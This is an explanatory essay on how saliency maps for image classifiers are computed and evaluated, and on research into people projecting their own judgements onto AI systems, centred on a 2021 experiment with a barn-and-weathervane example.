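# Saliency maps and telling one's own knowledge from an AI's

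## What saliency maps show and what has to be told apart

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that marks how much each region contributed to a trained classifier's output for a given class. It is usually a heat map that runs from red, for regions that mattered a lot, to blue, for regions that hardly mattered. Engineers use these maps to look for faults in a model. Psychologists also use them because people who have to predict an AI's answer tend to predict the answer they would give themselves, and a map might show them that the AI's answer depends on something else in the picture.

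Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested this with pictures such as one of a barn with a weathervane. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked whether it would label this picture "barn" or "flagpole". The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and it answered "flagpole". People rarely confuse barns with flagpoles, so someone who sees only the photograph will probably answer "barn" and predict the robot's label incorrectly. Some participants also saw a saliency map, which gave the building less weight than the weathervane. A participant who noticed this had some reason to answer "flagpole" while still being quite sure that the picture showed a barn.

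### Two judgements about one picture

That participant holds two judgements. Her first-order judgement is what she believes the right answer to be (barn), and her second-order judgement is what she believes the AI will answer (flagpole). Belief projection means using the first-order judgement to predict the AI's answer. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because if the person and the AI are both right most of the time, they agree most of the time. But it fails when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases that matter to anyone who checks an AI's work.

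Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, contrasts people's own knowledge with AI knowledge. "Knowledge" is a strong word here, since these studies record a choice of label. Philosophers usually require that a belief be true and that the person hold it for good reasons rather than by luck. In a labelling task, a lucky guess scores as well as a reasoned answer, and the AI's "knowledge" about the barn is a false output. Yang and colleagues also did not ask participants for their own label on each picture. They used the correct label from the dataset as a stand-in, on the grounds that people are good at this kind of classification.

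The second-order judgement has three scores. Prediction fidelity is the share of trials on which a person's prediction matches the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Sensitivity is that share among trials where the AI was right, and specificity is that share among trials where the AI was wrong.

In an example with ten photographs, the AI gets four right and six wrong. A participant correctly predicts the AI's answer on three of the four and two of the six. Her sensitivity is 75% (3/4), her specificity is 33% (2/6), and her prediction fidelity is 50% (5/10). None of these figures measures whether she knows what the photographs show.

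A fidelity figure means little unless one knows how often the AI was right. Guessing by coin flip would average 50% on sensitivity, specificity and fidelity. A person who always knows the right label and always assumes the AI chose it would match the AI on all four of its correct answers and on none of its errors, giving 100% sensitivity, 0% specificity and 40% fidelity. Yang and colleagues use this imaginary person as a reference point. In their experiment, where the AI was wrong on 100 of 150 trials, her fidelity would be 33%. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, it would be 90%, even though she had learned nothing about the AI. Most of the argument about saliency maps therefore depends on sensitivity and specificity.

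### How a program makes a map

The barn map came from essentially the same masking method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). It works by covering random parts of the picture many times and measuring the output each time. It requires no access to the inside of the network.

1. Draw a random mask, which is a grid the size of the image with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A 1 leaves the pixel as it is and a 0 turns it black.
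2. Multiply the image by the mask, so that only some patches remain visible.
3. Run the masked image through the network and note the probability it assigns to the class in question, here "flagpole".
4. After many masks, average them all, giving each mask a weight equal to the probability it produced.

Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 masks per picture. Writing $m_i(x)$ for the value of mask $i$ at pixel $x$, and $p_i$ for the probability of the class under that mask, the map at pixel $x$ is

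$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, m_i(x)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Three masks are enough to show how it works. Suppose the barn photograph has only three regions and each mask hides one of them. The probabilities are made up.

| Mask | House | Weathervane | Sky | Probability of "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hidden | visible | visible | 0.8 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | visible | 0.1 |
| 3 | visible | visible | hidden | 0.3 |

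The probabilities add up to 1.2. The weathervane is visible under masks 1 and 3, so its value is (0.8 + 0.3)/1.2, or about 0.92. The sky gets (0.8 + 0.1)/1.2 = 0.75, and the house gets (0.1 + 0.3)/1.2, or about 0.33. On a heat map the weathervane would be red. The sky's value may be too high, because the weathervane was also visible under mask 1 and could account for the high probability there. Three masks are too few to tell. With a thousand, the sky appears without the weathervane often enough for most of this error to average out.

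Petsiuk and colleagues instead divide by how often the masks leave the pixel visible. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains, each value is then the average probability of the class when that pixel is visible. In the example, the values become 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20. As long as the masks show every pixel equally often, the two versions differ only by a constant factor and the picture looks the same. Both teams also draw their masks as smooth patches instead of switching single pixels on and off. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that scattered single-pixel changes can make a network's output jump erratically, and that there are far too many possible pixel-by-pixel masks to sample well.

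For the 2021 maps, the label "flagpole" came from a variant of ResNet-50 with a different final layer, while the probabilities that weighted the masks came from the ordinary ResNet-50. So the maps show which regions push a closely related network towards the AI's answer. Because the two networks share their earlier layers, they probably respond to much the same regions, but that is an assumption.

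Gradient-based methods compute a map from the network's internals. The best known is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It starts at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. For each grid, it computes the gradient of the class score, meaning how much the score would rise if the values in the grid rose a little, and averages it into a single weight. It then adds up the grids in proportion to their weights and sets any negative totals to zero. In the networks used in the paper, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, and a program stretches it to the size of the picture. The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network, while the masking method needs a thousand runs.

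### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not what the model responded to there, a limit that Müller also stresses. Where the map marks the weathervane in red, the network may be responding to thin vertical metal, to any small shape against the sky, or to something in the photograph that has no name in English. The participant has to supply the explanation herself, using what she knows about barns and flagpoles. This matters for telling her judgement from the model's, because she interprets the map with the same knowledge it is meant to lead her away from.

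Blue regions are ambiguous too. In the worked example, the house scored 0.33 and appears in a cool colour. That score is equally consistent with a network whose output is unaffected by houses and one in which a visible house counts against "flagpole". Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class by setting negative totals to zero.

The map also doesn't match the task. The participant has to choose between two labels, so she would like to know why the output was "flagpole" and not "barn", but the map concerns only "flagpole". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different questions that call for different maps. Its example is fur texture, which may help explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. A person who doesn't know which question a map answers can easily misread it. The paper adds that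 there is still no consensus on what a saliency map is for, and that existing tests of quality mostly cover maps for a single class.

### Whether the maps are faithful

So far the assumption has been that a map is at least right about where the model was influenced. Researchers call a map faithful when the regions it marks are the ones that moved the output. (Faithfulness belongs to the map. Prediction fidelity is a score that a person earns. Some of the literature uses "fidelity" for both.)

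Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a saliency map shouldn't be judged by whether it marks the object. A network may have learned to recognise cars by the road under them, and a correct map would then mark the road. The same caution applies to a chest X-ray benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, in which seven saliency methods located signs of ten diseases less well than radiologists did. This result is a good reason not to use the maps for finding lesions, but it doesn't show whether the maps misrepresented the model or the model relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray. The researchers suspected that the problem lay in the maps, specifically in stretching a 14-by-14 grid to an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

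Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should degrade it. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces contours without using a trained model. For some other methods, the maps' values changed but the images could still mislead a viewer, because the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized.

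*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. It points out that the test pictures mostly held one centred object. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so the maps before and after randomisation can look alike through no fault of the method. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures from two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both objects for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. But they also concluded that if methods this different can all pass, passing shows very little. Randomisation has still become a routine check. For example, *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on crop diseases, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform once the later layers were randomised.

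Current work relies more on deletion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised. The tester removes regions one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the class. A faster drop indicates a more faithful map. The result can depend on how the regions are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) scored several saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier and varied only the removal method. When they painted regions black, random removal scored 0.355 (lower is better) and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps appeared little or no better than random. When they instead cut the same regions out of the network's internal computation, random removal scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. They attribute the first result to the blackened scans being unlike the training data.

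They conclude that rankings depend on the test protocol and that no method is always best. That's fair, but for maps of a specific class, the same two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, led under every kind of removal, and their margin over chance changed most. Elisha and colleagues compared ten methods on ordinary photographs and found the trends stable when they replaced black pixels with blur or noise. The MRI study also relied on 116 test scans and a classifier with 57% accuracy, so it may be more useful for learning how to run these tests than for choosing a method.

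Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable fell below 0.5. It adds that much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities, and that disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same settings.

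Masking maps like the one of the barn depend on the model, since the model's own probabilities are the weights. But those probabilities are its responses to photographs full of black patches, and Petsiuk and colleagues themselves warn that the shape of a patch can act as false evidence. For example, an oval piece of picture on a plain background may raise the probability of "balloon". It therefore seems reasonable to treat such a map as a rough indication of which parts of the photograph influenced the model. In experiments with people, a map can also change what they predict whether or not it is faithful, and Müller reports that automated quality scores for maps typically fail to match what user studies find.

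### Relying on an AI when one should

In Müller's terms, predicting the AI's answer is an AI-focused task, in which a person judges what the AI will do or whether it is sound. Most people who work with an AI face an image-focused task, in which they have to judge the image correctly and the AI is an aid. The goal in an image-focused task is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and you are wrong, and keeping your own answer when the reverse is true. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on this and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

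| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | Both answers are correct and nothing hangs on the choice | Keep one's own answer; switching is over-reliance |
| **Person wrong** | Follow the AI; refusing is under-reliance | Neither answer is correct, and only a fresh look at the picture helps |

We can learn little about which of these cells someone was in from how often they agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis make this criticism of much of the older work.

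A person who cannot tell her own judgement from the AI's cannot sort her cases into this table. If she has to decide whether to hand pictures over to the AI before she sees its answers, and she projects her own judgement onto it, she will expect it to agree with her every time. She won't anticipate the two cells in which the choice matters, because both are cases of disagreement. Once she sees the AI's answer, she can tell whether they disagree, but she still has to work out who is mistaken. If she assumes that the AI uses the same features as she does, she can rely only on her confidence in her own answer. She will also treat agreement as a second opinion, even though the AI may have reached the same label from something irrelevant in the background.

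Besides telling the judgements apart, she needs to work out whether the AI is relying on a good guide to the label. With the barn, a map centred on the weathervane gives her a reason to distrust the AI, because she knows what a barn looks like and can see that a weathervane is a poor guide. If she knows little about dogs and has to tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier, a map centred on the ears may well show her that the AI's answer rests on something she had not considered. But she can't learn from the map whether ears are a good way to distinguish the two breeds, because that depends on facts about dogs.

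## Why people expect an AI to judge as they do

Someone who has to predict the AI's label for the barn photograph usually knows almost nothing about the classifier, but she knows how the picture looks to her. Most of the evidence on why people fall back on their own view comes from studies in which they predict other people. Researchers have only recently run similar studies with language models.

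### Starting from oneself

Simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each put forward in 1986, holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. To predict what a friend will decide, you imagine being in her situation, make the decision yourself, and expect her to do the same. Gordon and Heal were arguing against the "theory theory", according to which people predict one another by applying an unspoken theory of how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that simulation saves people from having to store general information about why others act as they do. They go through the same process themselves and adjust for "evident disparities", such as a difference in skill.

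But you can only adjust for a difference you know about. A chess player facing a beginner can allow for the beginner missing a threat. The participant with the barn photograph knows that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but not that a weathervane might sway its output. She has nothing specific to adjust for, so when she simulates the robot's judgment, she arrives at her own answer.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, start from the assumption that people model an AI the way they model any other agent, and so expect its decisions to resemble their own until they learn otherwise. In support, they cite neuroscience on simulation and older experiments in which people treated computers as social agents and even attributed personalities to them. This evidence is fairly indirect, since a person can treat a computer as a social partner without expecting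 it to make the same judgments she would.

The best-known evidence about predicting other people is the false-consensus effect, the tendency to see one's own responses as relatively common. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports it in four studies. Discover magazine describes a study in which Ross asked students whether they would walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused expected most other students to choose as they had. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes the effect as reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and says it persists even after people receive accurate information about others.

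*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps. They stop at the first estimate that seems plausible, which is usually too early. Participants took longer to say that another person would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their estimates more self-centred, and incentives for accuracy made them less so.

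Knowing the right answer can also bias people's predictions of what others will say. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), gave participants companies' actual earnings and had them predict the forecasts of people who hadn't seen those figures. The predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, even though participants stood to gain by ignoring what they knew. Market trading cut the bias by about half. The barn case looks similar, because a participant who can plainly see a barn has to predict the output of a system that may have missed it.

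People can still learn from evidence about others. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, in *Prior Preferences Beneficially Influence Social and Non-Social Learning* (2017), had participants learn what another person liked. Participants used their own preferences as a first guess. This guess influenced their learning less as evidence came in, although their preferences kept affecting their choices. Starting from their own preferences could also improve performance when information was scarce. In the barn experiment, Yang and colleagues gave no feedback after each prediction, so participants could not use a series of results to correct a first guess.

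### A good guess that gives no warning

Whether projection is an error depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose a person sorts pictures into two categories and is right 95% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The four possible cases then have these shares:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| **Person wrong** | 4.5% | 0.5% |

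With only two labels, the person and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong. So they agree on 85.5% + 0.5% = 86% of pictures, and a person who projects has a prediction fidelity of 86%. Her sensitivity is 95%. Her specificity is 5%, because she predicts the AI's wrong answer only when she makes the same mistake (0.5/10).

Her predictions are even less useful than that 5% suggests. She correctly predicts an AI error only because she believes the wrong label too. She never expects the AI to be wrong, so projection gives her no warning of its errors.

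The AI agrees with her on 86% of pictures, so unless she has some way of telling the pictures apart, her best guess at its answer is always her own. To predict that it will disagree with her on a particular picture, she would need a clue that is more than six times as common when the AI disagrees with her as when it agrees (0.86/0.14 is about 6.1). A saliency map might provide such a clue.

These figures also depend on the assumption that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. People and classifiers may well find some of the same pictures hard. If all of the person's errors fell on pictures that the AI also got wrong, her fidelity would rise to 95% and her specificity to 50%, but she would still get no warnings.

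So projection is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the other party. It becomes a mistake when she gives too little weight to evidence about them. False consensus persists even after people receive accurate information, which suggests that they make this mistake about each other.

### Projection onto language models

Image tasks make it hard to tell whether people project their own judgments onto an AI, because these tasks have right answers. A participant who predicts that the AI will answer "barn" may be assuming that it judges images as she does, or she may think that "barn" is correct and that the AI is accurate. Separating these explanations requires questions on which people can reasonably differ.

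*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used questions of this kind. The study gave 300 people in the United States nine economic decisions, such as how much to gamble or how much to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot, in fact GPT-4o, made for a human user facing each decision. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice.

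The last column below answers the main question by giving the slope from regressing people's predictions on their own choices. A slope of 0 would mean that people's choices had no bearing on their predictions, while a slope of 1 would mean that the predictions differed from person to person by as much as the choices did.

| Decision | Average own choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Slope |
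|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.37 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.35 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.49 |
| Guess two-thirds of everyone's average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.40 |

The slopes across all nine decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and each was clearly above zero. On the gamble, someone who staked 10 tokens more than another participant predicted that the AI would stake nearly 4 tokens more. People's average predictions were also much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

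Participants may have remembered their earlier choices and reused them as predictions. He and colleagues checked this with a tenth decision, about how many of 200 tokens to give away. Participants had to predict the AI's choice without having made the decision themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving decisions predicted a more generous AI, while their choices in the gambles explained much less of their predictions. Participants therefore seem more likely to have projected their own generosity onto the AI than to have repeated earlier answers.

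The slopes are more convincing than the averages. In the guessing game, the average prediction was 48.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly what people would produce if they had no idea and guessed around the middle, but such guessing wouldn't produce the slopes. People who give different predictions of the same number can't all be right, but that alone doesn't make them unreasonable, because a person's own choice is some evidence about what choices are sensible.

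He and colleagues later had 300 new participants predict other people's choices. The slopes for the AI were on average 0.87 times those for humans, so people project onto a chatbot nearly as much as onto each other. This fits the proposal that people model an AI like any other agent. Participants did not project much less when they had experience with AI tools or spent more time on a prediction. Deliberation may not help much when people don't know which way to adjust.

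He and colleagues also model how projection could affect decisions to delegate. In their model, a person's ideal choice differs from the average person's by $\theta$, and the AI always makes the average person's ideal choice, so her loss from delegating is $\theta^2$. If she projects with strength $\rho$, she expects a loss of only $(1-\rho)^2\theta^2$. With $\rho = 0.4$, close to the average slope in the experiment, she expects 36% of the real loss and will hand over decisions that she should keep. The experiment didn't test this prediction, since the participants didn't delegate anything.

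Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for a different kind of projection, in which people expect an AI to find the same problems hard as humans do. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to human difficulty.

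Participants solved a problem and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered it correctly or, in another group, that a randomly chosen person had. For each percentage point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, confidence in a human fell by 0.65 points and confidence in ChatGPT by 0.32 points. The 911 people who judged ChatGPT gave it around a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They also revised their beliefs about ChatGPT as one would about a person, losing more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gaining more after a success on a hard one.

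Dreyfuss and Raux say that projection may result from limited information rather than a simple bias. Difficulty for humans is a reasonable first guess about difficulty for a machine, and nobody had told the participants that this guess would be wrong here.

Projection persisted even when people had plenty of evidence. In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans were better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy set to the human and the hard set to the AI. When the AI had a name and a typewriter effect, 34% of participants ended up using it for both sets, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain. *Does Anthropomorphic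 Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found no meaningful effect of human-like wording, but it measured attitudes on matters such as safety testing and the replacement of workers, which may stay the same even when people's predictions change.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 tasks.

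People revised their expectations in a pattern that a fairly small language model could learn to predict from the text of the questions. For example, the model predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would change people's expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. One might reason this way about a person's expertise, but the same reasoning can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players' positions in one football puzzle and got an almost identical one wrong.

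Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match eight models. GPT-4 ranked first when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, and last when they needed 99%. But the scores at 99% were all between 0.379 and 0.392, and they came from simulated human beliefs, so the reversal is only suggestive. The survey shows that people generalise in a structured way, but it had no group that judged humans, so it doesn't show that people use the same structure for humans and machines.

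In a more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. If people expect an AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do, failures on simple diagrams should lower their bids more. But the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bids did fall with the number of failures, from 27 cents after one to 21 cents after five.

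These results don't necessarily conflict. Participants in the diagram study saw ten results in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice, while those who revised their beliefs about ChatGPT had seen only one. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's if they can see what these are. Failures on easy tasks lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones, so their beliefs may have changed without much effect on their bids.

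### Do people see machines as different?

On a rival view, people don't treat machines as versions of themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) collects studies in which people saw AI systems as more objective and neutral than humans, and less self-interested. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated how well AI agents perform compared with their own performance, and expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

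The maths experiment supports part of this. Participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success on average, against 64% for a random person, and 43% of their estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%. They also thought a problem's difficulty for humans mattered about half as much for ChatGPT as for people. Participants therefore did not think of ChatGPT as just another human.

The rival view, that people see a chatbot as neutral and unlike themselves, does not easily explain the economic decisions. If it were right, generous and selfish people should have made similar predictions about the chatbot, and they didn't. Most likely, people expect an AI to be more capable than they are but still predict its particular decisions from their own.

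A participant who projects her own judgment onto the AI will predict "barn" for the barn photograph, and so will one who recognizes the barn and thinks the AI is a nearly flawless machine. High sensitivity and low specificity therefore don't show which view a participant holds. The difference would show on pictures where she is unsure, or where people disagree about the label. If she thinks of the AI as a superior machine, she should expect it to correctly label pictures that she can't, and her own hesitant guess should tell us less about her prediction.

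### Mistaking the machine's knowledge for one's own

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit themselves with knowledge that came from a machine. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some participants look up explanations online, such as how a zip works. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics without help, and the pattern held over nine experiments. In *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Ward reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Participants who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions were more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without Google.

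Eliseev and Marsh replicated the first finding in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability* (2023). People who searched for explanations were more confident than people who only read the same explanations. But readers who first saw a list of search results with short previews were as confident as those who searched. The cause may therefore be a feeling of familiarity rather than confusion about whose knowledge it is. In 2018 a large replication project failed to reproduce a related experiment from Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), in which hard questions had seemed to make people think of computers. That failure doesn't bear directly on whether searching inflates confidence.

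Something similar happens with chatbots. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments with about 500 participants, who did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, they typically thought they had answered 17 of 20 logic questions correctly, when the real figure was nearer 13. But they were judging their AI-assisted performance, so they may have trusted the AI's answers too much without believing they could have produced them alone.

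Someone who reads the AI's answers about terriers may come to think she can tell the breeds apart herself. This error is different from projection and may need a different remedy. She would probably learn more from trying to identify a few pictures without the AI than from a saliency map.

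## The 2021 experiment on predicting an image classifier

Yang and colleagues believed their experiment with the barn photograph was the first to examine what belief projection means for explaining an AI. They recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and excluded 25 who had taken less than a second per trial. The other 631 completed 150 trials each. A session paid $2.50 and lasted roughly 15 minutes, or about six seconds per picture. The results therefore concern quick predictions rather than the slow inspection a radiologist or engineer might give a map.

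### The task and its 15 versions

Each trial showed participants one picture and two categories to choose from, as in the barn example. They never found out whether they had predicted correctly.

The groups differed in three ways. The categories had either their real names, such as "Barn" and "Flagpole", or the generic names "Category A" and "Category B". Some groups also saw four example pictures, two from each category, which were either "helpful" or "random" (explained below). Some groups saw saliency maps, either as colours over the picture or as blur. These options combine to give 18 versions. Yang and colleagues left out the three with generic names and no examples, because participants could only have guessed between "A" and "B". The table gives the number of participants in each of the remaining 15.

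| | Real names, no examples | Real names, helpful examples | Real names, random examples | Generic names, helpful examples | Generic names, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No map** | 76 | 35 | 34 | 38 | 36 |
| **Blurred map** | 65 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 34 |
| **Coloured map** | 71 | 33 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

They added the blurred version because the usual heat-map colours can clash with those of the photograph, and because unimportant regions stay visible under the colours and may draw attention. The blurred version keeps the regions that mattered to the AI's prediction sharp. It blurs the rest by giving each pixel the average value of the patch around it, which is up to 30 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

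Groups with both examples and maps saw a map for each of the five pictures, while groups with maps alone saw one map. In the version with both, the on-screen text described the highlights as the parts of the image the robot was looking at and repeated the warning that the robot sometimes made mistakes.

### Choosing the pictures

The classifier was the variant of ResNet-50 with a different final layer. Its top prediction was right 53% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Yang and colleagues used the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often pictures from each category receive each label. They chose the trials in four steps.

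1. They drew 25 categories at random from each of four groups: the 100 that the AI classified most accurately, the 100 most easily confused with those, the 100 it classified least accurately, and the 100 most easily confused with those.
2. They recorded the AI's answers to the training pictures from these 100 categories, and kept the pictures for which its answer was also one of the 100.
3. From these they drew 50 pictures that the AI had labelled correctly and 100 that it had labelled incorrectly.
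4. They gave each picture two options. If the AI was wrong, the options were the correct label and the AI's answer. If it was right, they were the correct label and one of the two categories most easily confused with it.

The experiment ended up with 83 categories. The AI was wrong on two thirds of the trials, although participants had heard only that it "sometimes" made mistakes.

The fourth step also limits what can be learned from a prediction. When the AI was wrong, its answer was the only incorrect option on the screen, so a participant who suspected an error did not have to work out which one. In the barn example, anyone who thought the AI wouldn't say "barn" had to answer "flagpole", whether or not she had noticed the weathervane.

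Yang and colleagues also needed to measure how easy each pair of categories was for people. Seven raters went through the trials and marked each one "familiar" if they thought they could match the two labels to the pictures correctly. A pair's familiarity score is the average of these ratings, with 1 for familiar and 0 for unfamiliar. The trials contained 167 different pairs, counting barn against flagpole separately from flagpole against barn. Because the scores are based on what seven other people believed about a pair, they are only a rough guide to how sure a given participant was about a given picture.

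### Bayesian Teaching

The "helpful" examples came from Bayesian Teaching, a method that treats explanation as a teacher's choice of what to show a learner. The method grew out of research on human teaching. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) contrast a teacher with a random source of examples. Someone explaining the word "cat" could point at any object in the room and say whether it is a cat, or point at a cat chosen at random. A good teacher picks the cat that best rules out the other things the word might mean. The best choice depends on what the learner would otherwise conclude, so the teacher needs a model of the learner.

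Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula. The probability that the teacher selects an explanation is proportional to the probability that it would lead the learner to the intended conclusion, multiplied by how likely the teacher was to consider that explanation to begin with:

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

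Here $\Theta$ is the intended conclusion and $x$ is a candidate explanation. $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the learner's probability for that conclusion after seeing $x$, according to the teacher's model of the learner. $P(x)$ is the candidate's prior weight, which can favour explanations that are simple or take little effort. The sum runs over all candidates.

In the experiment, the intended conclusion was the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right. For the barn photograph, the examples were supposed to lead people to "flagpole". A candidate $x$ was a set of four pictures, two of flagpoles and two of barns, and every set had the same weight beforehand. The learner model compares the photograph with each pair of examples. Writing $d$ for the photograph, $\tau_F$ for the two flagpole pictures and $\tau_B$ for the two barn pictures, it computes

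$$f_L(\text{flagpole}) = \frac{f(d \mid \tau_F)}{f(d \mid \tau_F) + f(d \mid \tau_B)}$$

where $f(d \mid \tau)$ measures how well the photograph fits the category that the two examples come from. Yang and colleagues call the result the simulated explainee fidelity. It is the chance that someone who reasons like the learner model would predict the AI's answer after seeing these four examples.

Suppose there were only three candidate sets, with these made-up values.

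| Set of four examples | Fit to flagpoles | Fit to barns | Learner model's probability of "flagpole" | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagpoles beside buildings; close-ups of barn doors | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Bare flagpoles against the sky; whole barns with weathervanes | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The probabilities in the fourth column add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the last column. A teacher following the formula would usually show the top set, because after those pictures the barn photograph looks more like the flagpole examples than the barn examples.

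The real dataset offered around 100 billion possible sets for each trial, so Yang and colleagues searched about a million of them. They chose sets by the learner model's probability of the AI's answer, rather than drawing them in proportion to the selection probabilities. The helpful groups saw sets for which the learner model's probability was above 0.8. For the random groups, they spread this probability evenly between 0 and 1 across the 150 trials. It was therefore below 0.4 on about 60 of those trials, where the "random" examples would have led the learner model to the wrong prediction.

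The learner model had the same architecture and parameters as the AI, but it classified each photograph from four example pictures, whereas the AI had learned from about 100,000. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a network trained on labels from people is good at predicting how people label things. But in the formula for $f_L$, the two labels start out equally likely, and only the examples make one more likely than the other. A participant who projects starts out leaning strongly towards "barn". Because the learner model has no such leaning, using it to select examples did not account for projection.

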